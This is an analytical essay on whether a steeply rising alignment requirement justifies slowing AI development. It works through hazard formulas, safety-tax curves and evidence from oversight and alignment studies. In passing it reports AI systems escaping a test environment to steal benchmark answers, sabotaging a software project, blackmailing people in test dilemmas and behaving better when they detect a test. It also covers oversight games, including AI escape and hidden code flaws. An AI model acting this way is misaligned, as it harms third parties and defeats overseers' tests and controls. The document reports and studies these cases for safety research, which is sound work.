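# Does a steeply rising alignment requirement justify slowing AI?

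## The claim and the quantities in it

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a system) and testing. AI systems are improving quickly, and many researchers worry that safety research is not keeping up. Developers and governments can respond in two broad ways, by putting more people, money and computing power into safety research or by slowing the development of stronger systems to give that research more time. Slowing can mean anything from a modest cut in the pace to a complete pause.

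One argument for slowing AI is that stronger systems need more safety knowledge, and that the extra amount needed grows with each step up in capability. A research effort that was adequate last year can then fall short this year even if it hasn't shrunk. On this argument, extra research helps less and less, while extra time becomes more useful.

### The argument in four steps

1. The safety knowledge that a system requires rises faster than the system's capability.
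2. Research adds to the stock of safety knowledge at a limited rate.
3. The risk of catastrophe grows with the shortfall, meaning the knowledge required minus the knowledge people have.
4. So reducing the pace of capability growth is worth more than it would be if the requirement rose along a flatter curve.

The conclusion is that a slowdown is worth more on a steep curve than on a flatter one. This doesn't show that a slowdown is worth doing, because it also has drawbacks: AI's benefits arrive later, rivals may carry on, and computing power accumulates in the meantime. The premises don't establish how large those drawbacks are.

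The argument depends heavily on the premise about research. If stronger AI systems can do safety research themselves, the stock may also grow faster and faster, and a steep requirement need not produce a shortfall.

### The quantities

Capability, written C, is how much an AI system can do, expressed as a single number. Using one number is a simplification, since a system can be very good at mathematics and poor at running a shop. Safety knowledge, written S, is the stock of methods for making, understanding and testing safe systems. It is a stock because a method discovered today keeps protecting later systems, at least in part. The safety yield is the amount that a month of research adds to S.

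The requirement curve, R(C), gives the safety knowledge needed to keep a system of capability C within a chosen level of risk. The idea comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024), an essay about dangerous technologies in general. For some safety problems, which the essay calls "once-and-done", the curve levels off. For example, builders who switch to fire-resistant materials can keep using them in much larger buildings. Computer security is an ongoing problem, and its curve keeps climbing because new infrastructure keeps opening new routes of attack. Each level of risk that people might tolerate has its own curve, which is higher when the tolerated risk is lower.

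A curve is convex when it bends upward, so that each further unit of capability requires more additional safety knowledge than the last. A curve can rise steeply without being convex. The line R = 50C is steep, but each further unit of capability along it requires the same 50 units of knowledge. The argument depends on that amount increasing as capability grows.

The hazard is the current chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe over that period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The probability is slightly below 12 percent because the months after a catastrophe add no further risk. Multiplying twelve monthly survival chances of 0.99 and subtracting the result from 1 gives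 almost the same figure. H and the probability are nearly equal when both are small, but the gap widens as they grow, and a 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

Two kinds of danger make up the hazard. People face state hazard for as long as a model is in use, so it builds up month by month, and its size depends on how capable the model is. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model with unknown properties, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Suppose, for illustration, that state hazard is 0.01 a month and that one step up in capability carries a step hazard of 0.05. Taking the step over a year gives H = 0.17, a probability of about 16 percent. Taking it over two years gives H = 0.29, or about 25 percent. The total is higher because state hazard builds up for another year, so slowing down helps only if somebody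 uses the extra months to learn something that lowers the hazard.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, puts all of this into one formula. Gan's paper is an economic model of a developer that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In the notation used here, the hazard is

[h(C) + k(C) × pace] × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard before any protection, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and pace is the speed at which capability rises. Gan measures safety knowledge by the protection it gives: adding about 0.69 to S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard.

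Suppose a regulator caps the hazard at c a month. Even a developer that has stopped advancing must keep h(C) × e^(−S) at or below c, so it needs S to be at least ln(h(C)/c). That minimum is the requirement curve, R(C). Written in terms of R, the state hazard is c × e^(R − S), which is an exact version of the premise about shortfalls. When the shortfall, R − S, is zero, the hazard equals the cap. A shortfall of 0.69 doubles the hazard, and a shortfall of 1.39 quadruples it.

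Gan then attaches numbers, taking the main judgments from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. They are scenario values, and nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The scenario runs for 18 months at full speed (the usual division of computing power and no restraint), from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outdoes top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Even with safety research going on throughout, the hazard climbs from 0.0047 a month to 1.20. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1.)

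Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times Gan's cap of 0.0492. Bringing it under the cap takes 4.05 units of S, or 5.8 halvings. With every chip assigned to safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months of learning, during which it has no computing power left to advance capability. In this scenario, raising safety research's share of computing power twentyfold, from 5 percent to 100 percent, speeds up learning by a factor of only 2.74. That factor comes from an assumption about diminishing returns, so it illustrates the premise about research but is not independent evidence for it.

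### A toy example

A simpler numerical example makes the argument easier to follow. Capability, C, starts at 10 and rises by 1 a year. The stock of safety knowledge starts at 100 and rises by 20 a year. The units are arbitrary and differ from Gan's, so a shortfall of 25 here can't be converted directly into a hazard. The example compares two curves for the requirement, R, the straight line R = 10C and the convex curve R = C².

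| Year | Capability | Safety knowledge | Required if R = 10C | Required if R = C² | Shortfall if R = C² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 120 | 110 | 121 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 140 | 120 | 144 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 200 | 150 | 225 | 25 |
| 10 | 20 | 300 | 200 | 400 | 100 |

On the straight line, the requirement rises by 10 a year while research supplies 20, so the stock's lead grows by 10 a year. On the convex curve, the requirement after n years is (10 + n)², or 100 + 20n + n². The stock is 100 + 20n, so the requirement exceeds it by n². This gap is barely visible in the first two years, which makes the curves hard to tell apart early on.

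The table also shows why pace matters more on the convex curve. If capability in year 10 were 19 instead of 20, the requirement would be 10 units lower on the straight line and 39 units lower on the convex curve, where it would fall from 400 to 361. In year 1, the same one-unit reduction in capability would lower the convex requirement by only 21 units. An extra unit of safety research adds one unit to the stock in any year and on either curve.

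A shortfall can also open up without any curvature. If the requirement stays a straight line but capability rises by 3 a year instead of 1, the requirement grows by 30 a year while the supply grows by 20, and the shortfall after n years is 10n. Slowing down would close it. So the argument that capability is rising too fast is different from the argument that the requirement bends upward, although both lead to the same recommendation.

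### Earlier cases for slowing down

Four well-known arguments for slowing AI, or for being able to slow it, appeared between 2022 and 2026. None of them depends on the alignment requirement being convex, so evidence against convexity would not refute them, and their popularity is not evidence for convexity.

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) addresses people who already fear catastrophe from AI but dismiss slowing it as futile or extreme. Much of the essay covers cases where societies have held back valuable technologies out of caution, including human cloning, nuclear energy and much medical research.

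Grace also disputed the idea that AI developers are in an arms race, where building is the best move whatever the other side does. In one of Grace's games, a player who builds loses one unit, and if either player builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose ten. If only one player builds and there is no disaster, the builder takes ten units from the other. Building alone therefore loses one unit on average, while neither player loses anything if both hold back. If the other side builds, joining in loses six units on average and abstaining loses ten, so the best move is to copy the other player. This result depends on how likely disaster is, and would be the same whether the requirement curve were flat or steep.

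A few months later, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) popularized the idea of a pause in AI policy. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. It drew more than 31,000 signatures, but TIME reported that the most powerful people at the AI companies did not sign. The letter does include one rising standard, that developers' confidence in a system's safety should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects", but a linear increase would fit that description as well as a convex one. Its main complaint was that laboratories were already racing to build systems nobody could understand or control, without adequate planning.

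The fullest treatment is Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It builds on three "security factors":

- safety progress, the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely;
- risk evaluation, the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves;
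- capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back development when safety demands it.

Carlsmith had introduced the factors a year earlier with a simple picture. A developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful system it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful system it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. In the toy example, the safety range is the highest capability whose requirement the current stock can meet. On the straight line, the range reaches 20 by year 5, when the frontier is at 15. On the convex curve, it reaches only 14.1 in year 5 and 17.3 in year 10, when the frontier is at 20. The range on the convex curve widens more slowly each year even though research continues at the same rate. Carlsmith did not draw this conclusion and, in a footnote to the original diagram, took no position on how the safe limit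 has been moving.

In the 2026 essay, Carlsmith makes a simpler argument: safety progress takes time, and people fail if at any stage they lack the time to make the next one safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Carlsmith does expect the requirement to keep returning, and argues that safety standards should apply afresh at each new level of capability and that nobody should count on one long pause to solve the problem for good. This is the ongoing problem Cotton-Barratt describes, but without a specific claim about how the requirement rises. To judge how long to wait, Carlsmith weighs how much risk falls with each year of delay against the other dangers people face in the meantime.

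The most recent of the four is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that 1,224 employees of leading AI developers published on 28 July 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it in full. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed the statement, and both companies endorsed it. By September it had more than 1,300 signatories, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

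The background was a security breach in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a benchmark (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The statement's signatories wrote that once AI systems automate AI research, there is a real risk that capability "accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control" the results. In the toy example, this acceleration corresponds to capability rising by 3 a year instead of 1.

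Individual signatories held different views. One OpenAI employee, quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that alignment needs continual investment and cannot be solved just once. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a planned approach better than a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Dean Ball of OpenAI, in a comment in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

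In that debate, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quoted, came closest to the shortfall argument. He wrote that capability gains had already begun "outstripping our adaptive capacity". The slow human work between model releases used to give researchers time to probe new abilities and devise safeguards, and automation is removing that time. Hammond proposed putting artificial buffers between releases. The case for them rests on how fast models arrive, and it would hold even if each new model needed no more additional safety knowledge than the last.

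## Choosing units and drawing the requirement curve

Capability has no natural unit. Two analysts can agree on which of two AI systems is more capable but disagree about how much more. The choice of scale can determine whether the requirement curve bends upward.

### The same facts on different scales

In the toy example, the requirement curve R = C² is convex. If a second analyst measures capability as D = C² instead, the requirement becomes R = D, a straight line. Both indices rank every system in the same order, so no comparison between systems can prove either one wrong.

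| Year | C | D = C² | Required (R) | Safety knowledge | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 121 | 121 | 120 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 144 | 144 | 140 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 169 | 169 | 160 | 9 |

Both analysts find the same shortfall. The first says that capability is rising steadily, by 1 a year, while the requirement bends upward. The second says that the requirement is straight and capability is accelerating, rising by 21 one year, 23 the next and 25 the year after. An analyst can straighten any rising curve, or bend any straight one, by choosing a suitable index, so the claim that the requirement is convex means little without a stated index.

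The shape of the requirement curve also depends on the units of safety knowledge. Gan counts knowledge by how many times it halves the hazard. Suppose a model's hazard before any protection equals the cap at capability 0 and doubles with each further unit of capability. At capability 1, 2, 3 and 4, the hazard is 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the cap, and bringing it back to the cap takes 1, 2, 3 and 4 halvings. The requirement is therefore a straight line even though the hazard grows exponentially. It would bend upward only if the hazard grew faster than exponentially. An analyst who recorded the reduction factors (2, 4, 8, 16) instead of the halvings would draw a steeply convex curve from the same facts.

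Halving the risk means the same thing at every level of capability, but it can take more work at one level than at another. If the first halving takes 10 researcher-months, the second 20, the third 40 and the fourth 80, the running total is 10, 30, 70 and 150. A requirement that is a straight line when measured in halvings is then convex when measured in researcher-months.

### Measuring by inputs

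Cotton-Barratt's remedy, in *Safety tax functions*, is to measure both axes by inputs, meaning the work it takes to reach a given level.

1. Score each level of capability by the total work that people would expect to need to reach it, in dollars or researcher-months. Score each level of safety the same way. Dividing the safety total by the capability total gives the safety tax, which is spending on safety as a fraction of spending on capability.
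2. Redraw the curve on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples. Spending on a technology can grow a thousandfold over its life, and ordinary axes squash the early years into a corner. On logarithmic axes, each constant safety tax is a 45-degree line, with higher taxes above lower ones.
3. Compare the slope of the requirement curve with 1, the slope of those lines. Where the curve is steeper, the required tax is rising. Where it is shallower, the tax is falling.

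The slope on these axes is the percentage rise in required safety spending for each 1 percent rise in capability spending. Suppose developers have spent $10 billion on capability and need $1 billion of safety work, a tax of 10 percent. If they raise the capability total to $100 billion, at a slope of 1 they need $10 billion of safety work, and the tax stays at 10 percent. At a slope of 2 they need $100 billion, a tax of 100 percent. At a slope of one half they need about $3.2 billion.

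Logarithmic axes don't solve the unit problem by themselves. If D = C², then R = C² and R = D describe the same facts, but the first has a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 1. Agreeing to measure by inputs settles which one to use. After that, switching from dollars to euros doesn't change the slope.

The test matters for any rule that gives safety a fixed share of resources. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from a laboratory that uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and 50 percent for capability research, which is a tax of 10 percent. The paper also cites a call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If a developer spent exactly a third that way and the rest on capability, its tax would be 50 percent. If the curve's slope stays above 1, either ratio would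 eventually be too low.

One weakness of measuring by inputs is that the totals mix the cost of research with the cost of running a system safely, as Cotton-Barratt acknowledges, and the running cost may be easier to cut. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the fewer than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which would require someone to identify those tasks. If such an agent cost ten times as much to run and handled 1 percent of otherwise similar tasks, the average running cost would rise by 9 percent, compared with 900 percent if it handled all of them.

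A curve based on today's costs can also shift as AI improves. In a follow-up essay, *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) points out that AI will eventually do much of the research on both capabilities and safety. If it speeds up capability research sooner than safety research, the required tax rises, and in the opposite case it falls.

### A rising tax is different from a convex curve

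The curve R = C² + 100 is convex everywhere. The 100 is a fixed requirement that developers must meet however weak their system is. The curve's slope on logarithmic axes is 2C² ÷ (C² + 100).

| C | R = C² + 100 | Extra R per unit of C at that point | R ÷ C | Slope on logarithmic axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 125 | 10 | 25 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 500 | 40 | 25 | 1.6 |

Up to C = 10, the tax falls because developers are spreading the fixed part of the requirement over a growing total. Beyond that, the tax rises because the curve's increasing steepness outweighs this effect. A convex curve guarantees that the tax never falls only if the curve starts from zero.

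The tax can also rise when the requirement curve is a straight line. Suppose systems below C = 5 need no safety work, and from there on the requirement is R = 10C − 50. Each extra unit of capability above 5 requires 10 more units of knowledge, but the ratio of R to C rises from 5 at C = 10 to 7.5 at C = 20.

### Knowledge required per month

The safety tax helps people divide a budget, but not decide how fast to develop AI. That decision depends on how much additional knowledge is required each month, which is the slope of the requirement curve on linear axes multiplied by the pace of capability. When this rate exceeds the safety yield, the requirement is growing faster than researchers' knowledge.

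On R = C², the slope at C = 10 is 20. If capability rises by 1 a year, the requirement grows by 20 a year, or about 1.7 a month, which is exactly what research supplies in the toy example. At C = 20 the slope is 40, so the same pace raises the requirement by 40 a year, and developers would have to halve their pace to bring that back to 20. The analyst who uses D also gets 40 a year, because the slope at D = 400 is 1 and capability on that scale is rising by 40 a year. The units of capability cancel out, so the requirement's yearly growth is a better guide to pace than the shape of the curve.

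Even if the requirement rises in a straight line with capability, the work needed each month can keep increasing. Suppose each step up in capability requires one more halving of the hazard. If the first step takes a year, the next six months and the third three months, researchers must achieve one halving a year, then two, then four. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. If each tenfold increase needed the same extra safety knowledge, which nobody has established, the yearly requirement would have roughly doubled.

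The monthly requirement can rise even when the requirement curve bends downward. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the model's state hazard before any protection reaches the cap at about month 12. Gan's equations imply that over the remaining six months, the knowledge required per unit of capability falls by about a third. But the pace of capability growth rises about sevenfold, so the requirement increases from about 0.5 halvings a month to about 2.5.

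A supporter of slowing down therefore has to show that the monthly requirement is outpacing the safety yield. Halving the pace of capability progress immediately halves the monthly requirement, whatever the shape of the curve.

### Plateau, climb and peak

The safety tax levels off for a once-and-done problem and keeps rising for an ongoing one. *Safety tax functions* also describes a third pattern, in which the tax peaks and then declines. Cotton-Barratt thinks most dangerous technologies probably follow it. A technology with little power needs little safety work. Once it is mature, nothing important is left to discover about it, so the tax covers only running it safely. In between, the tax also includes safety research. There could also be several peaks, or none higher than the final level.

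The table gives invented numbers for each pattern, in billions of dollars spent to date, with the safety tax in brackets.

| Capability spending | Safety needed: plateau | Safety needed: climb | Safety needed: peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 (10%) | 0.1 (10%) | 0.1 (10%) |
| 10 | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) | 2 (20%) |
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 40 (40%) | 80 (80%) |
| 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 800 (80%) | 400 (40%) |
| 10,000 | 5 (0.05%) | 16,000 (160%) | 1,000 (10%) |

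The first two rows are the same in every column, so a developer that has spent $10 billion can't tell from its own records which pattern it is following. In the last column, the tax declines after the peak, but the safety total keeps growing.

Some researchers doubt that AI will follow the plateau. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the idea that alignment is missing only "one clever idea" and predicts that it will need many rounds of experiments and growing computing power. Its graphs show intuitions, not data.

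How hard a peak is to manage depends on how high it is, how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts. Cotton-Barratt thinks a tax that never exceeded 0.1 percent would be fairly easy to pay, while a tax of 1,000 times capability spending would take very serious coordination. A sudden rise is harder to meet than a gradual one. In the last column of the table, moving from $1 billion to $10 billion of capability spending takes about 21 cents of new safety work per dollar, and moving from $10 billion to $100 billion takes 87 cents.

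The curves for different levels of tolerated risk form contours, like those on a map, that show the risk for any given tax. The contours lie close together when people understand a problem well and extra safety mostly means adding backups. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. In Gan's units, halving the tolerated hazard always raises the requirement by one halving, but the tax needed to achieve that halving is unknown.

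### Where the peak might be

In the follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt expects the peak to come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than humans at research and strategic planning.

On this view, systems at about human level have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. They would struggle to gain independent power or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, since that takes enormous computing resources. They might try to steer a laboratory from inside, but its staff would be watching for that and would control the hardware. Strongly superintelligent systems could do far more damage, but by then earlier systems would have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment. The middle period is when capability research is most likely to be automated far ahead of safety research, because capability progress is easier to score and safety research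 may require philosophical judgment.

The claim about human-level systems now looks too optimistic. The incident in which two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems is a reason to doubt that developers can reliably contain such systems, although it doesn't refute the idea that the harm would be limited, because the models gained no lasting power. A human-level system could also do lasting damage without any independent power if it were helping to design its successor. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced that it built an "automated research intern", which makes that possibility more concrete.

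The expected decline depends on getting through the middle period safely, because the tax falls only if trustworthy AI systems have done the research. Cotton-Barratt argues that there must be some way to build a mind that thinks safely with little oversight. Even if that is true, researchers may not find it in time. Cotton-Barratt also accepts that a new kind of AI could make old safety methods obsolete, which could produce another peak.

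Will Aldred, in a comment on the essay, doubted that AI systems would acquire the necessary philosophical judgment. Even assuming that a superintelligence was trying to do what its users wanted, Aldred gave it a 30 or 40 percent chance of having that judgment by default. One reason was that OpenAI's o1 model had improved most on questions with clear right answers, and philosophy has few of those. Cotton-Barratt replied that safety research needs only a weaker skill, reasoning well about factual questions that can't be tested directly, and that developers could select for it using small artificial problems whose answers they already know. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on the skill carrying over from artificial problems to real ones.

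Some evidence supports the idea that capability research will be automated first. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a clear acceleration on several measures since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Much safety research consists of such tasks.

Other parts of the argument concern risk, not the size of the tax. Cotton-Barratt expects coordination to be easier by the time of strong superintelligence, because the dangers will be better understood. That would make people more likely to accept the tax, but it wouldn't lower it. Cotton-Barratt also argues that in the middle period any field of research might advance much faster than the others, and concedes that the field could be safety. This makes the size of the tax harder to predict, but doesn't show that it will be larger. The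 case for a peak in danger is therefore stronger than the case for a peak in the requirement, and Cotton-Barratt is "not super confident" of either.

### How long to slow down

If the requirement curve levels off, one delay is enough. For example, if the final requirement is 30 units above the current stock and research adds 20 units a year, an 18-month pause closes the gap, and developers can then return to full speed.

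*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) also treats the delay as a single wait, before one launch whose risk falls as safety research continues. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, some of whom will die of other causes while they wait. The best delay is short when safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon drops, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays come at fairly slow rates between these extremes, though most are still under ten years. The model doesn't cover a requirement that keeps climbing after the launch.

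If capability keeps climbing, a pause only delays a shortfall. Suppose developers on the curve R = C² pause for a year at C = 10 while research adds its usual 20 units. If they then resume at a pace of 1 a year, the shortfall after n years is n² − 20, which becomes positive after about 4.5 years. After a two-year pause, it would take about 6.3 years. To avoid a shortfall permanently, developers would have to keep slowing down, to a pace of 0.5 a year at C = 20 and 0.25 a year at C = 40, unless the safety yield also grew.

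If the tax peaks, the slowdown can be temporary, and it should come around the peak. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* similarly recommends spending as much of the slowdown as possible close to the dangerous level of capability, where safety experiments are most informative, though it adds that this period has no sharp boundaries. A falling tax is a poor signal for when to end the slowdown. In the table above, the tax halves between $100 billion and $1,000 billion of capability spending, but that stretch requires $320 billion of new safety work, about four times as much as the one before it. Developers can return to full speed only when researchers can produce safety knowledge as fast as full-speed development requires it.

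## Checking the curve against current evidence

Researchers can observe how AI systems behave, which depends on the shortfall in safety knowledge, but nobody can observe the requirement curve directly. If a new model behaves worse than the last one, the requirement may have jumped, or the developer may have neglected safety research. Better behavior could likewise reflect either a flat curve or more safety work by the developer.

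The table shows this ambiguity with invented changes between model generations, measured in halvings of the hazard, as in Gan's model.

| Growth in requirement | Growth in knowledge | Change in hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Halves |
| 4 | 5 | Halves |
| 1 | 0 | Doubles |
| 5 | 4 | Doubles |

Someone who sees only that the hazard halved can't tell a flat curve with modest research from a steep curve with a huge research effort. Watching more generations doesn't help, because each one adds two unknowns but only one observation.

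### What would identify the curve

A developer could measure the curve by fixing an alignment standard and recording how much work each new generation of models takes to meet it. The standard might be misbehavior in at most 1 percent of audit scenarios not used in training. The work would include researchers' time, computing power and training data. It would also include the effort spent developing methods inherited from earlier models, since the new model depends on those too.

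Detecting a bend in the curve takes data from at least three generations, because two give only a slope. On the toy curve R = C², a straight line through the requirements at capability 10 and 11 predicts 142 at capability 12, while the curve gives 144. The developer would have to measure effort to within about 1 percent to notice the difference. No leading developer appears to have published a record of this kind.

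A partial substitute is to apply the same safety method to models of different capability. Any rise in the failure rate then comes from the rising requirement, because the knowledge hasn't changed.

### Overseeing a stronger model

The clearest experiment of this second kind tested scalable oversight, in which weaker, trusted AI systems supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent. They gave each model an Elo score in both roles, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. They then compared those scores with the models' general ability, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers.

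From the fitted scores, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points stronger in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
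| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Overseer |

A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so the Debate figure is less reassuring than it looks. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Using more steps makes each one easier, but adds chances to fail because every step has to succeed. Suppose the final opponent is 500 points ahead in general ability and 300 ahead at the game, and that extra general ability helps both roles equally. The paper's equation then gives a 15 percent chance of success with one step, 18 percent with two and 16 percent with three.

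The results support a requirement that rises with the capability gap more strongly than one that rises with capability itself. In three of the four games, the overseer gained more from general ability than the opponent did, so oversight in those games gets easier if trusted overseers improve as fast as the models they supervise. Backdoor Code was the exception, but stronger models did better there because they were more likely to write a flaw that worked, not because they were better at hiding a working flaw from the overseer.

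The study also couldn't have found much curvature. Engels and colleagues assumed that skill at a game rises in a straight line with general ability, apart from flat stretches where a model is too weak to play or has nothing left to learn. They call the straight line a simplification. Under the Elo formula, an overseer needs to be about 382 points better at the game to win 90 percent of the time, however strong the opponent is. So if the opponent's skill rises in a straight line, the skill required of the overseer does too.

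The players were models from early 2025 or earlier, and they deceived because they were prompted to. A model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

### Whether alignment training carries over

The requirement would rise more and more steeply if developers had to train a model separately for each kind of situation and the number of situations grew faster than capability. Suppose each pair of a model's skills creates a new situation to cover. A model with 10 skills has 45 pairs and one with 20 has 190, so doubling the skills roughly quadruples the work. If training in a few situations carries over to the rest, most of that extra work is unnecessary.

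Anthropic's researchers have published evidence on both sides. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term program of fully explaining neural networks toward work that it expects to help safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is a growing need to investigate why models misbehave. That suggests the work is increasing, but the update includes no measure of effort for comparing model generations.

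Seven months earlier, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, had reported training that carried over surprisingly well. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, took the harmful option in 22 percent of cases on average. The researchers tried several sets of training data, whose size they measured in tokens (pieces of words):

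- About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaved well, reduced the rate only to 15 percent.
- A set of about the same size, in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning, reduced it to about 3 percent, and enlarging that set to 85 million tokens brought it to about 1 percent.
- Just 3 million tokens of a different kind, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, did as well as the 85 million.

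The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader audit of misaligned behavior. A separate experiment cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent by training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs.

This comes close to the measurement that would identify the curve, because it compares the effort needed to reach roughly the same result. But it compares two training methods for one model, so it doesn't give the curve's slope. It shows that a better method can cut the training data needed by a factor of 28. The token count leaves out the research that produced the method, which is the part that counts as new safety knowledge.

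The two findings are compatible because only some training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its earlier safety training was tied to one character. They also found that training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score without improving results on separate audits. Nobody has shown whether the training that does carry over will work equally well on much stronger models.

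Known failures may be fairly easy to repair. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of failure, such as deception and privacy violations, one at a time. It improved the target benchmarks in all ten without making the models less capable. This counts against a steeply rising requirement for problems that researchers can already measure. But the paper calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and failures that no benchmark covers could follow a different curve.

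### Comparing model generations

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. The later models are better aligned by this measure, which counts against the idea that alignment inevitably worsens as capability grows. But Anthropic had also improved its safety training between these models, so the comparison can't show whether the alignment requirement stayed flat or rose and was met by more research.

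Resistance to misuse has improved too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. When the UK government announced AISI's first trends report, it said the time testers needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. This figure measures the attackers' effort, so an analyst would also need to know how much work the developers put into the defenses to place it on the requirement curve.

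Other problems have persisted across models. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic had turned off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two alignment problems that Anthropic had already described in the system cards (safety reports) of earlier models. Anthropic knew about these problems and had not fixed them, though outsiders can't tell how hard it tried.

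AISI later replayed the scenario with several models and published the results in October 2026 as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Suppose a model attacks in 40 percent of the runs it takes to be real and never attacks when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 10 percent of runs as tests, its overall attack rate is 36 percent. If a later version recognizes 60 percent, the overall rate falls to 16 percent, even though its behavior in real situations hasn't changed.

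In the replay, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate, which weakens that explanation. Its behavior may not have depended much on whether it thought the harm was real. It may also have disbelieved what it was told, and newer models may respond differently. Looking only at runs in which a model doesn't mention a test wouldn't settle the question, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes evaluations for misalignment as "still nascent".

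Declining monitorability also makes comparisons over time harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. If an existing safeguard stops working on stronger models, developers have to replace it just to maintain the same protection. Each new generation then requires more work, and a good test result is less reliable evidence that developers have done it.

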